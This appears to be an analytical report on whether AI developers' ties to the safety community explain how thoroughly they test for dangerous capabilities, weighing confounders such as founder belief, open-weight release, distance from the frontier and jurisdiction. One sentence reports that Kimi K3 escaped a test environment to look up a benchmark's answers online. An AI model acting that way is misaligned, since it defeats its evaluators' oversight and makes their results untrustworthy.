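There is a standard formula for the error that comes from leaving out a confounder. If belief is the only confounder and has the same straight-line effect on testing in both groups, then

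bias = effect of belief on testing × (average belief of strongly tied developers − average belief of weakly tied developers)

In the invented scores used earlier, strongly tied developers averaged 75 for thoroughness and weakly tied ones averaged 30, a gap of 45 points. Their founders' concern, also scored from 0 to 100, might average 80 and 30 respectively. If each point of concern adds half a point of thoroughness, the 50-point difference in concern creates a bias of 0.5 × 50 = 25 points, and ties account for the other 20 points of the gap.

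For belief to explain the whole gap, each point of concern would have to add 0.9 points (45/50) to a company's score. A company with a completely worried founder would then score 90 points higher than one with an indifferent founder, which is extreme but possible. Now suppose the founders of weakly tied developers are also fairly worried, averaging 60. The difference in belief is then only 20 points, so each point of concern would have to add 2.25 points, and going from indifference to complete worry would add 225 points on a scale that stops at 100. Belief can't explain the whole gap in that case. Each worried founder at a weakly tied company is therefore valuable evidence, because each one reduces the share of the gap that belief could explain.

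A rough comparison is possible with public data if we count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as strongly tied and the other six developers in the index as weakly tied, although Meta is a borderline case. In the index's risk assessment section, the first three each have a C+ (2.3 points) and the other six average 0.33, a gap of 1.97 points.

One crude measure of belief is whether a founder or chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. According to the institute, at least one did at all three strongly tied developers, but at only one of the other six, xAI, where two co-founders signed. The share of developers with a signatory therefore differs by 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 between the groups. To explain the whole 1.97-point gap, having a signatory would have to add 1.97/0.83 = 2.4 points to a developer's grade, slightly more than the distance from an F to a C+.

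The weakly tied developers give a hint of how much founder belief affects grades. xAI has a D− (0.7 points), and the other five average 0.26. That difference of 0.44 would make the bias 0.44 × 0.83 = 0.37 points, or about a fifth of the gap. If Zhang's signature on the other statement also counts as belief, the estimate falls almost to zero, because Z.ai has an F. The estimate depends too much on how one company is classified to support a firm conclusion. Still, anyone who claims that belief explains the whole gap would have to show that belief has a much larger effect at strongly tied developers than at xAI or Z.ai, or that signatures measure it very poorly.

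The effect of belief can also be overestimated. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people a fixed trait that had no effect on their choices, made similar people more likely to be linked, and let everyone copy their neighbours. The trait still came to predict the choices. Similarly, if worried founders mostly know one another and copy one another's tests, worry will seem to cause testing even if only the copying does. Correcting for this inflated effect of belief would then remove some of the founders' genuine influence on one another.

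### Beliefs that the community helped to create

The calculation so far assumes that founders formed their beliefs independently of the safety community, which has spent years trying to persuade people like them and may have succeeded. In 2014, the year of his remark about the biggest existential threat, Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by philosopher Nick Bostrom that is central to the community's thinking. Altman praised the same book in a 2015 blog post on why people should fear machine intelligence. Wang gave his warning about biological weapons in a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

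If the community created some of the difference in belief between the two groups, belief is partly a mediator, and removing all of its effect understates the community's influence. In the invented example, belief accounts for 25 points of the gap. Suppose 30 of the 50 points of difference in concern come from the community's books, talks and arguments. Those 30 points add 15 points of thoroughness, so the community is responsible for 35 points of the gap, 20 through ties and 15 through belief.

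This objection is right in principle, but nobody knows how much the community shaped founders' beliefs. People who choose to read a book about the dangers of AI may already be worried, and those who write a paper with Hendrycks probably agreed with him beforehand. Similarity and influence are as hard to separate here as they were for ties. Some founders might have reached the same view without the community's influence, since Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control.

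The right adjustment therefore depends on the question. To estimate the effect of ties, an analyst should adjust for what founders believed before the first tie formed, but not for later changes of mind, because an adviser may have caused them. An estimate of the community's whole contribution to the gap is more honest as a range. In the example, the range runs from 20 points, if the community had no part in the difference in belief, to 45, if the community created all of that difference.

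## Open-weight release as a confound

Open-weight release is another possible confounder. In the Future of Life Institute's index, three of the six weakly tied developers usually release the weights of their strongest models, while none of the three strongly tied developers does.

As with founders' beliefs, the bias from release mode is the effect of open release on testing multiplied by the difference between these shares, 0 − 3/6 = −0.5. There are reasons to expect open release either to lower or to raise thoroughness. If it lowers thoroughness by 20 points out of 100, the apparent effect of ties is 10 points too large, and if it raises thoroughness by 20 points, the apparent effect is 10 points too small.

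### Why releasing weights could change testing

A developer that hosts its model can protect it with refusals, filters and account bans, and thorough testing includes attacks on those protections. Anyone who downloads a model can remove them, so a developer of open weights has less reason to test them. It also has fewer remedies if a test reveals a dangerous capability. It can retrain the model or withhold the weights, so a company determined to release may prefer not to test for such capabilities. Both effects reduce testing by open-weight developers, which exaggerates the effect of ties to the safety community, especially if the measure of thoroughness gives a lot of credit for testing safeguards.

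Open-weight developers can also leave testing to other people, who do it for free. The Beijing company Moonshot put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated the model jointly and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Irregular, a private evaluator, also tested the model. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it reported that Kimi K3 was substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before.

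The bias from outside testing depends on which tests an analyst counts. If only a developer's own tests count, a company that relies on outsiders looks careless, and ties seem to matter more than they do. Counting every published test gives Moonshot credit for other people's work and makes ties seem to matter less than they do, so it is worth recording who ran each test. Outsiders can also test a model without its weights. CAISI, for example, tested two hosted models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, alongside Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking.

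A developer may also argue that its release has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little danger because people can already download a model about as capable. A company that trails other open-weight developers can make this argument instead of testing, which again exaggerates the effect of ties. But a company that wants to show the argument is true has to run more tests, because it must evaluate its rivals' models as well as its own.

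Before OpenAI released two open-weight models, together called gpt-oss, in August 2025, it compared the larger one with other developers' open models, at first mainly DeepSeek's R1-0528, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). SecureBio found that a version of gpt-oss modified for misuse generally did better than R1-0528 on biology tasks. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both competitive with the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that its release wouldn't significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

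Two weakly tied developers thus made it easier for a strongly tied one to justify a release. Other companies can now cite gpt-oss to justify their own. If they do, the marginal risk argument could gradually weaken testing everywhere, and a comparison between strongly and weakly tied developers might not detect the change.

The main reason to expect more testing of open models is that nobody can recall the weights. If people misuse a hosted model, its developer can add a filter or close their accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't add protections to gpt-oss or revoke access after release. A developer that takes this seriously will test more thoroughly before release. If developers with weak ties test more because their weights are open, they will look more like developers with strong ties, which hides part of the effect of ties.

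### The overlap requirement

The usual remedy is to compare strongly and weakly tied developers that release their models in the same way. This requires overlap: an analyst can adjust for a factor only if both groups contain developers with each value of it. In symbols, for every release mode x,

0 < P(strongly tied | release mode = x) < 1

The nine developers in the index don't meet this requirement:

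| Usual release mode | Strongly tied | Weakly tied |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | xAI |
| Mixed | None | Meta, Alibaba |
| Open weights | None | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral |

Only the hosted row has developers in both columns, and one column in that row contains a single company. The other two rows contain no strongly tied developers, so nobody can observe how a strongly tied developer tests when it releases its best models openly.

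A regression that adjusts for release mode still produces an estimate. In the index's risk assessment section, each strongly tied developer scores 2.3 points and xAI scores 0.7, so the adjusted effect of ties is 1.6 points, compared with a raw gap of 1.97. The other five developers don't affect that estimate. A higher grade for DeepSeek, for example, would change only the estimated effect of open weights.

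Release mode and founders' beliefs each appear to explain the same remaining 0.37 points because, among the six weakly tied developers, xAI is the only one that hosts its models and the only one whose founders signed the 2023 extinction statement. The grades can't show which of these facts, if either, accounts for xAI's slightly better result.

Adding developers would help only if some filled the empty cells, and most of this year's open releases don't. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of key open-weight models, which for 2026 lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and three versions of Z.ai's GLM-5. Differences in capability make the problem worse, since Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the four highest-ranked models were closed and the next four were open.

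Amazon may become a useful exception. It usually hosts its models, but *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) discusses its Ergo among the newest open releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Ergo 177 days behind the proprietary frontier. If a count of Amazon's ties to the safety community found many, Amazon would be a strongly tied company with a fairly capable open model, though still only one such company.

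### OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma

Another way to find some overlap is to compare models instead of developers. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models alongside their hosted ones, and Meta's move from open towards closed weights allows a similar comparison over time.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework, a safety framework that tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model reaches "High" capability in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The larger gpt-oss model did not reach High in any of the three areas. OpenAI then trained two versions of it, one for biology and one for hacking, to imitate what a skilled, well-funded attacker might produce, and concluded that neither reached High.

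The biology tests ranged from answering questions about creating a threat to finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The modified model did well on written questions but worse than experts at correcting protocols. The hacking tests included competition puzzles and five simulated networks. No model OpenAI tested completed an attack on any of the networks, even with hints.

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang reviewed how OpenAI had built the modified versions. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Since METR and SecureBio belong to the safety community, OpenAI's ties to that community directly helped make this test thorough.

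The hosted models went through many of the same tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say they tested the modified versions with the hacking evaluations OpenAI had reported for o3, a hosted model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI mainly added comparisons with other open models and training to maximise dangerous skills. Even the modified versions weren't entirely new, because OpenAI had already made non-refusing versions of some hosted models. But gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, so its capability can't explain the additions. Wallace and colleagues attribute both to open release, after which attackers can retrain the model and OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene.

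Open weights probably led OpenAI to test more, but the same may not be true of DeepSeek or Mistral. A company that already works with METR and has its own testing staff may respond to an irreversible release by testing more, while a company without them may rely on outsiders and the marginal risk argument. If so, open release makes testing more thorough in one group and less thorough in the other, and no single adjustment for release mode would be correct.

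The evidence on Google's Gemma is thinner. Wallace and colleagues cite the 2024 Gemma report as an example of estimating harm by how often a model refuses unsafe prompts, and object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. But Google's report on Gemma 2, from the same year, also includes tests of hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the ability to spread without human help. Google found that the models knew little about those weapons. It had developed tests of this kind for Gemini, its hosted family, so it didn't drop dangerous capability evaluations when it released weights. It is unclear whether Google tried as hard to draw out Gemma's abilities as Gemini's.

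Both companies' open models are also limited as evidence because test results can determine which models become open. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI had meanwhile treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. If a developer releases weights only when a model passes, release mode is partly a result of testing. Adjusting for release mode would then remove some of the difference that an analyst is trying to explain, especially if ties to the safety community led the developer to test before deciding.

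### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has few known ties to the safety community and never signed the Seoul commitments. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in later training. It removed both from the version it meant to release and kept the general coding tasks.

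Moonshot then compared the released model with a version that had kept the security material. Each had three attempts at writing working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also reports scores for two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
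| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the model would otherwise have gained over K3. Filtering achieved little in absolute terms, because anyone can now download a model that is far better at hacking than its predecessor. It made more difference relative to other open models, because it kept the released model from beating DeepSeek's.

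The precaution presumably made K3.1 Pro worse at helping organisations inspect and secure their own software, which Moonshot sees as a benefit of open models, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model probably lost little ordinary coding ability, since it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test.

A developer evidently doesn't need strong ties to take such a precaution. OpenAI did something similar when it roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, though Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biological skills. Moonshot also measured the effect of its precaution, which counts as a dangerous capability evaluation. But that evaluation covers only hacking, and a company can be careful about hacking while neglecting biology or loss of control.

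Moonshot's motive is harder to establish. It said it didn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a reason specific to open release. If that was the real reason, Moonshot, a developer with weak ties, was more careful because it couldn't recall the weights after release. A comparison that ignores release mode would then understate the effect of ties.

Moonshot may have had other motives. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI-driven malware generation and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. The proposal probably came too late to cause the decision, because Moonshot had to remove the material before or during training, but the company may have expected such rules. It was also under pressure from Washington, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping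 a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Any of these could have given Moonshot a reason to take a visible precaution, even if it had no particular fear of catastrophe.

The score change can't distinguish between these motives, since the model would have lost the same 9.5 points under any of them. Internal messages from before the training run would be better evidence, as would a model that Moonshot hosted and whose weights it never meant to release. If Moonshot left the security material in that model, it probably removed the material from K3.1 Pro because of open release or the rules and publicity that come with it.

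## Distance from the capability frontier

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, stronger hosted models were already on the market. The same is true of most models from developers with weak ties to the safety community. Frontier distance is the number of months by which a developer's best model trails the most capable public one. If the developers closest to the frontier have both the most ties to the safety community and the most reason to test, anyone who compares developers without accounting for distance will attribute some of its effect to ties.

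### Why a trailing developer may test less

A trailing developer can reasonably expect its model to be less dangerous than the leaders'. If a rival tested an equally capable model last year and found nothing alarming, repeating the tests probably won't reveal much. The developer can also argue that releasing its model adds little risk, since stronger models are already public.

Trailing developers also tend to have less money and staff. The research group Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that OpenAI used almost seven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. If both companies bought the same tests, the bill would be a much larger share of DeepSeek's costs.

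The argument from lower capability gets weaker as the frontier advances. Safety depends on how far a model is from a dangerous level of capability, and a developer six months behind the leaders will pass that level about six months after they do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a report from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model from the trailing developer Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits before users had received the fixes.

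### Framework clauses about competitors' models

Some safety frameworks take account of what competitors have already released. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks in October 2025 did this explicitly or implicitly.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Since October 2024, the policy has let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that lowering its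 own safeguards won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind may relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

These clauses concern safeguards and don't excuse anyone from testing. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon put the comparison into the risk assessment itself. In Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. This definition would nearly exempt a trailing developer, because a stronger public model could almost always cause the same harm. Microsoft and Amazon assess how much a model adds to the tools people already have, which could include other models.

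Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such clauses reliably, because a company rarely knows enough about a rival's capabilities and safeguards. Even if a company had perfect information, lowering its safeguards could increase risk. A terrorist may not know that the rival's model is more helpful, may find it hard to switch, or may gain from using both.

Being behind the frontier is the weakest excuse for skipping tests when the risk is loss of control, because every additional model is another chance for it to happen. In the brief's example, each risky model has a 1 percent chance of causing such an event. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent for two models and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent for ten. The tenth model adds 0.9 points, almost as much as the first. Being behind is a better excuse for skipping tests of whether a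 model helps attackers.

Competitor clauses aren't a sign of weak ties either. All three developers with strong ties have one, while the brief lists none for Magic, Naver, G42 or Cohere, even though these four trail the frontier and could invoke such a clause more often.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, whose component tests change between versions, and a Progress Index for comparing models over time. Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers, so it measures user preferences more than what a model could help an attacker do. METR's time horizon is the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person.

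An analyst can convert a score into a lag by finding the first leading model that scored as well and counting the time since its release. Raschka did this with the Progress Index, and Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them with private questions. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and found that its gap was typical of Chinese models.

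| Source | Measure | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Mozilla | METR time horizons | Open-weight models | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Open-weight models | 4–6 months |
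| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Open-weight models | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the lag is defined. Epoch AI's four-month figure counts an open model as matching an older leader unless the leader is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro grew by 29 days in 29 days because Moonshot released nothing stronger in that time. The lag at release is the better figure here because that is when the developer had to decide how much to test.

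A lag in months also doesn't show how different two models are. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the leaders can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old, whereas in DeepSeek's own figures it matched models released about two months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports a lag of 2.2 months on the Intelligence Index. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. The shorter lags are therefore probably underestimates.

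General capability can also be a poor guide to a specific danger. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. It never used one to run code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on answers from Anthropic's models, which block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned other skills more easily than hacking. K3 was well behind the leading models, but it still completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

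### Comparing developers at equal capability

The main remedy is to compare developers when their models were equally capable instead of on the same date:

1. Choose a capability measure before looking at anyone's safety tests.
2. Take a trailing developer's model and find the first leading model with about the same score.
3. Collect the dangerous capability tests that each developer documented when it released its model.
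4. Compare the two sets.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Kimi's developer has weak ties to the safety community, while Anthropic, which develops Claude, has strong ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users.

| Area | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
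|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Could help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts | None known |
| Hacking | Several test suites, including ExploitBench | One test of writing exploits, with and without security training material |
| Automating AI research | Well below Anthropic's own researchers; METR's outside testing agreed | None known |
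| Misaligned behaviour | Risk of catastrophic harm low, raised from very low | None known |
| Resistance to misuse | No critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards | None known |

Anthropic documented tests in more areas at the same level of general capability, so Moonshot's lower capability can't explain the whole difference. But the table includes only the tests the companies published. As Maier points out, Moonshot's announcement is a launch post and not a technical report, so the company may have run tests that it left out.

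The biology result also weakens the argument that a trailing model is probably safe. If K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 in biology as well as in general capability, it could help someone make a known weapon, and anyone can download it. K3's weak hacking results are a reason to doubt that K3.1 Pro is as capable in biology, but only a test would show whether it is. Anthropic's published result therefore gave Moonshot a reason to test more.

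The risks tested don't fit the distance explanation well either. A developer that tested less because stronger models were already public would drop tests of misuse before tests of loss of control, but Moonshot's one documented test is of misuse.

The choice of comparison model can change the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro would be paired with GPT-5 based on CAISI's measurements, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 based on the Intelligence Index, and with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 based on DeepSeek's own figures. These four comparison models come from two developers and were released over about seven months, during which testing practices may have changed. An analyst should report the results for every plausible comparison model and trust only the findings that hold for all of them.

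### What later developers inherit

Matching developers on capability means comparing them at different dates, and the later developer works under different conditions. Some of the tests it needs already exist. For instance, Carnegie Mellon University has made ExploitBench public, so Moonshot could use a test that appears in Anthropic's system card without having to design it. A later developer can also read the leaders' results, and its customers and governments may by then expect testing.

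In a hypothetical example, a strongly tied developer scores 75 for thoroughness today and scored 60 six months ago, when its model was as capable as a weakly tied developer's model is now. The weakly tied developer scores 40, so the gap is 35 points when both are scored today and 20 points when their models are equally capable.

| Comparison | Strongly tied | Weakly tied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
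| Same date, different capability | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Same capability, different date | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Same capability and same date (unobserved) | 70 | 40 | 30 |

The last row assumes that cheaper tests and changed expectations would add 10 points if the strongly tied developer tested its older model today. Matching on capability then understates the gap by 10 points, while ignoring capability overstates it by only 5. Matching would instead exaggerate the gap if developers have grown less willing to test, or if a later developer cites old results instead of running its own tests.

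Leading developers' smaller models offer a partial solution because they can match a trailing developer's best model in both capability and release date. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026, five weeks before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 and V4 Pro scored 800, which means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task are roughly a third higher. But OpenAI may have tested the smaller model lightly because it had already tested the full GPT-5.4, an option DeepSeek didn't have. The comparison should therefore count tests of the larger model where OpenAI relied on them.

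### Developers that don't fit

If distance from the frontier largely determined how much developers test, those near it would test much more thoroughly than those far behind. Meta fits this pattern reasonably well. Its Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, one point below GPT-5.4, and eight outside organisations tested a recent Meta model.

xAI doesn't fit. Grok 4 scored 147.4 in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3 at 147.3, which put xAI at or near the frontier. Yet a year later it received its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. Lack of money is an unlikely explanation, because Epoch AI's speculative estimates have xAI using about seven and a half times as much computation for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. xAI may have fallen behind since then, but a company that could pay for Grok 4 could also have paid for thorough tests.

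Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere are exceptions in the other direction, because all four published safety frameworks even though they were well behind the leaders. All four had signed the Seoul commitments, which is a more likely reason for publishing than the danger of their models. A framework places little burden on a trailing developer if its thresholds are far above anything the developer expects to build soon, so these four are weak evidence about testing. They would be stronger evidence if they had run demanding tests on models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

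### Ties as a cause of frontier position

All these adjustments assume that a developer's position is unrelated to its ties, but ties may have helped some developers reach the frontier. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer to work at a company that shares their concern, and some of them are very good at building models. Early money from funders of safety work may also have helped. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Both companies later raised far larger sums elsewhere, so it is hard to say how much the early money contributed to their present position.

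If ties to the safety community move developers closer to the frontier, distance is a mediator, meaning that part of the ties' effect comes through it. Suppose ties add 10 points to a developer's thoroughness directly and also bring it six months closer to the frontier, with each month adding another 2 points. The total effect is 10 + 6 × 2 = 22 points, but a comparison of developers at equal distance would show only 10, because it leaves out the 12 points that come from being closer. Matching models on capability has the same drawback.

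Leaving distance from the frontier out of the analysis is no safer, because distance can also affect a developer's ties to the safety community. Evaluators have good reason to approach the developers with the most capable models, so those developers may form more ties.

Adjusting for distance can introduce a bias. Suppose both ties and wealth help a company reach the frontier. A weakly tied company that gets there is then likely to be rich, as Meta is, and a rich company can pay for more tests. Comparing it with a strongly tied company at the same distance would make ties look less important than they are.

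As with founders' beliefs, the cleanest adjustment would use each developer's distance from the frontier before its first ties to the safety community, but some developers had no such position that early. Open Philanthropy's grant came a year before OpenAI's first GPT model, and Tallinn invested in Anthropic nearly two years before the company released Claude.

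## Jurisdiction and regulation

Strongly and weakly tied developers also tend to operate under different laws. In the Future of Life Institute's index, all three strongly tied developers are American, if Google DeepMind is counted with its parent company, while four of the six weakly tied ones are Chinese or French. Differences in law could therefore explain some of the difference in testing. But people from the safety community helped write some of these laws, so adjusting for law may also remove part of the community's influence from the comparison.

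### What the laws require

| Rules | In force | Whom they cover | What they demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 | Strictest duties above 10^25 training operations | Testing |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Disclosure |
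| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, much as in California | Disclosure and a yearly audit |
| China's binding rules on generative AI | 2023 | Service providers, with no computing threshold | Security assessment, but not for catastrophic risk |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary | Same providers | A method for that assessment |

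The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk". AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the threshold as 10^25 operations of training computation. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, a year after they began to apply. A developer can comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to run evaluations that are at least state of the art, with some open-ended testing, and suggests uplift trials as one method.

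The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that other parts of the AI Act and the Code are "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

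California's law requires much less. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new frontier model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill sets no particular standards. Developers need only say whether and how they assess such risks. A company could therefore skip uplift trials without breaking the law unless its framework promised them, in which case it could face a penalty of up to $1 million.

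Under SB 53, information that a model outputs doesn't count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it from a source other than a foundation model. A trailing developer therefore can't justify not testing for a danger by pointing out that a rival's model already provides the same information.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the same revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

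Illinois went further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit. The auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own framework, so they could confirm that it ran the tests it promised without showing that those tests were demanding. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither state's law can explain any testing so far, except by companies that prepared early.

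The Future of Life Institute found that, as of June 2026, China had no binding national rule on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Other binding rules require providers to file their algorithms with regulators and carry out security assessments before release, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 is voluntary in name, but regulators refer to it when they judge those assessments.

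Other Chinese documents come closer to calling for dangerous capability evaluations, but they are not binding. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends regular safety testing and names loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among high-risk capabilities, though its detailed evaluation clause covers only hacking.

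### How jurisdiction confounds the comparison

A developer's home country can affect both its ties and its apparent thoroughness:

- home jurisdiction → ties
- home jurisdiction → law → testing
- home jurisdiction → how much of the testing outsiders can see

The safety community works mostly in the United States and Britain, so a company in Hangzhou has fewer chances to hire from it than one in San Francisco. The Hangzhou company also answers to different regulators. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments partly because their government has different expectations of them. Such a company might do little safety testing because it has weak ties, because Chinese law doesn't require it, or both. The three Chinese developers in the index all have weak ties, so comparing them with developers elsewhere can't separate these explanations.

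The third arrow makes developers' published records differ even where their safety practices do not. A Chinese developer that gives its security assessment to a regulator may publish nothing about it. Europe has a milder version of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that SB 53 requires developers to publish information that the EU Act requires them to give directly to regulators. A developer below California's thresholds could therefore send careful evaluations to EU regulators and publish nothing.

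Companies also label the same test differently. Anthropic and Z.ai both reported results on CyberGym, which measures whether a model can find or reproduce vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic presented its result for Claude Opus 4.7 as part of a cyber risk assessment. Z.ai presented GLM-5's score of 43.2 percent as an ordinary benchmark result, and the institute judged it unrelated to risk assessment. That judgment is fair, because Z.ai's report drew no conclusion about danger from the score. But an analyst who counts only tests that companies call safety tests will partly measure how well those companies know the safety community's vocabulary.

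An analyst who searches only in English will miss Chinese documents and probably also ties to Chinese safety organisations, so a Chinese developer will look more isolated and less careful than it is. At a minimum, the analyst should search for ties and tests in the developer's own language.

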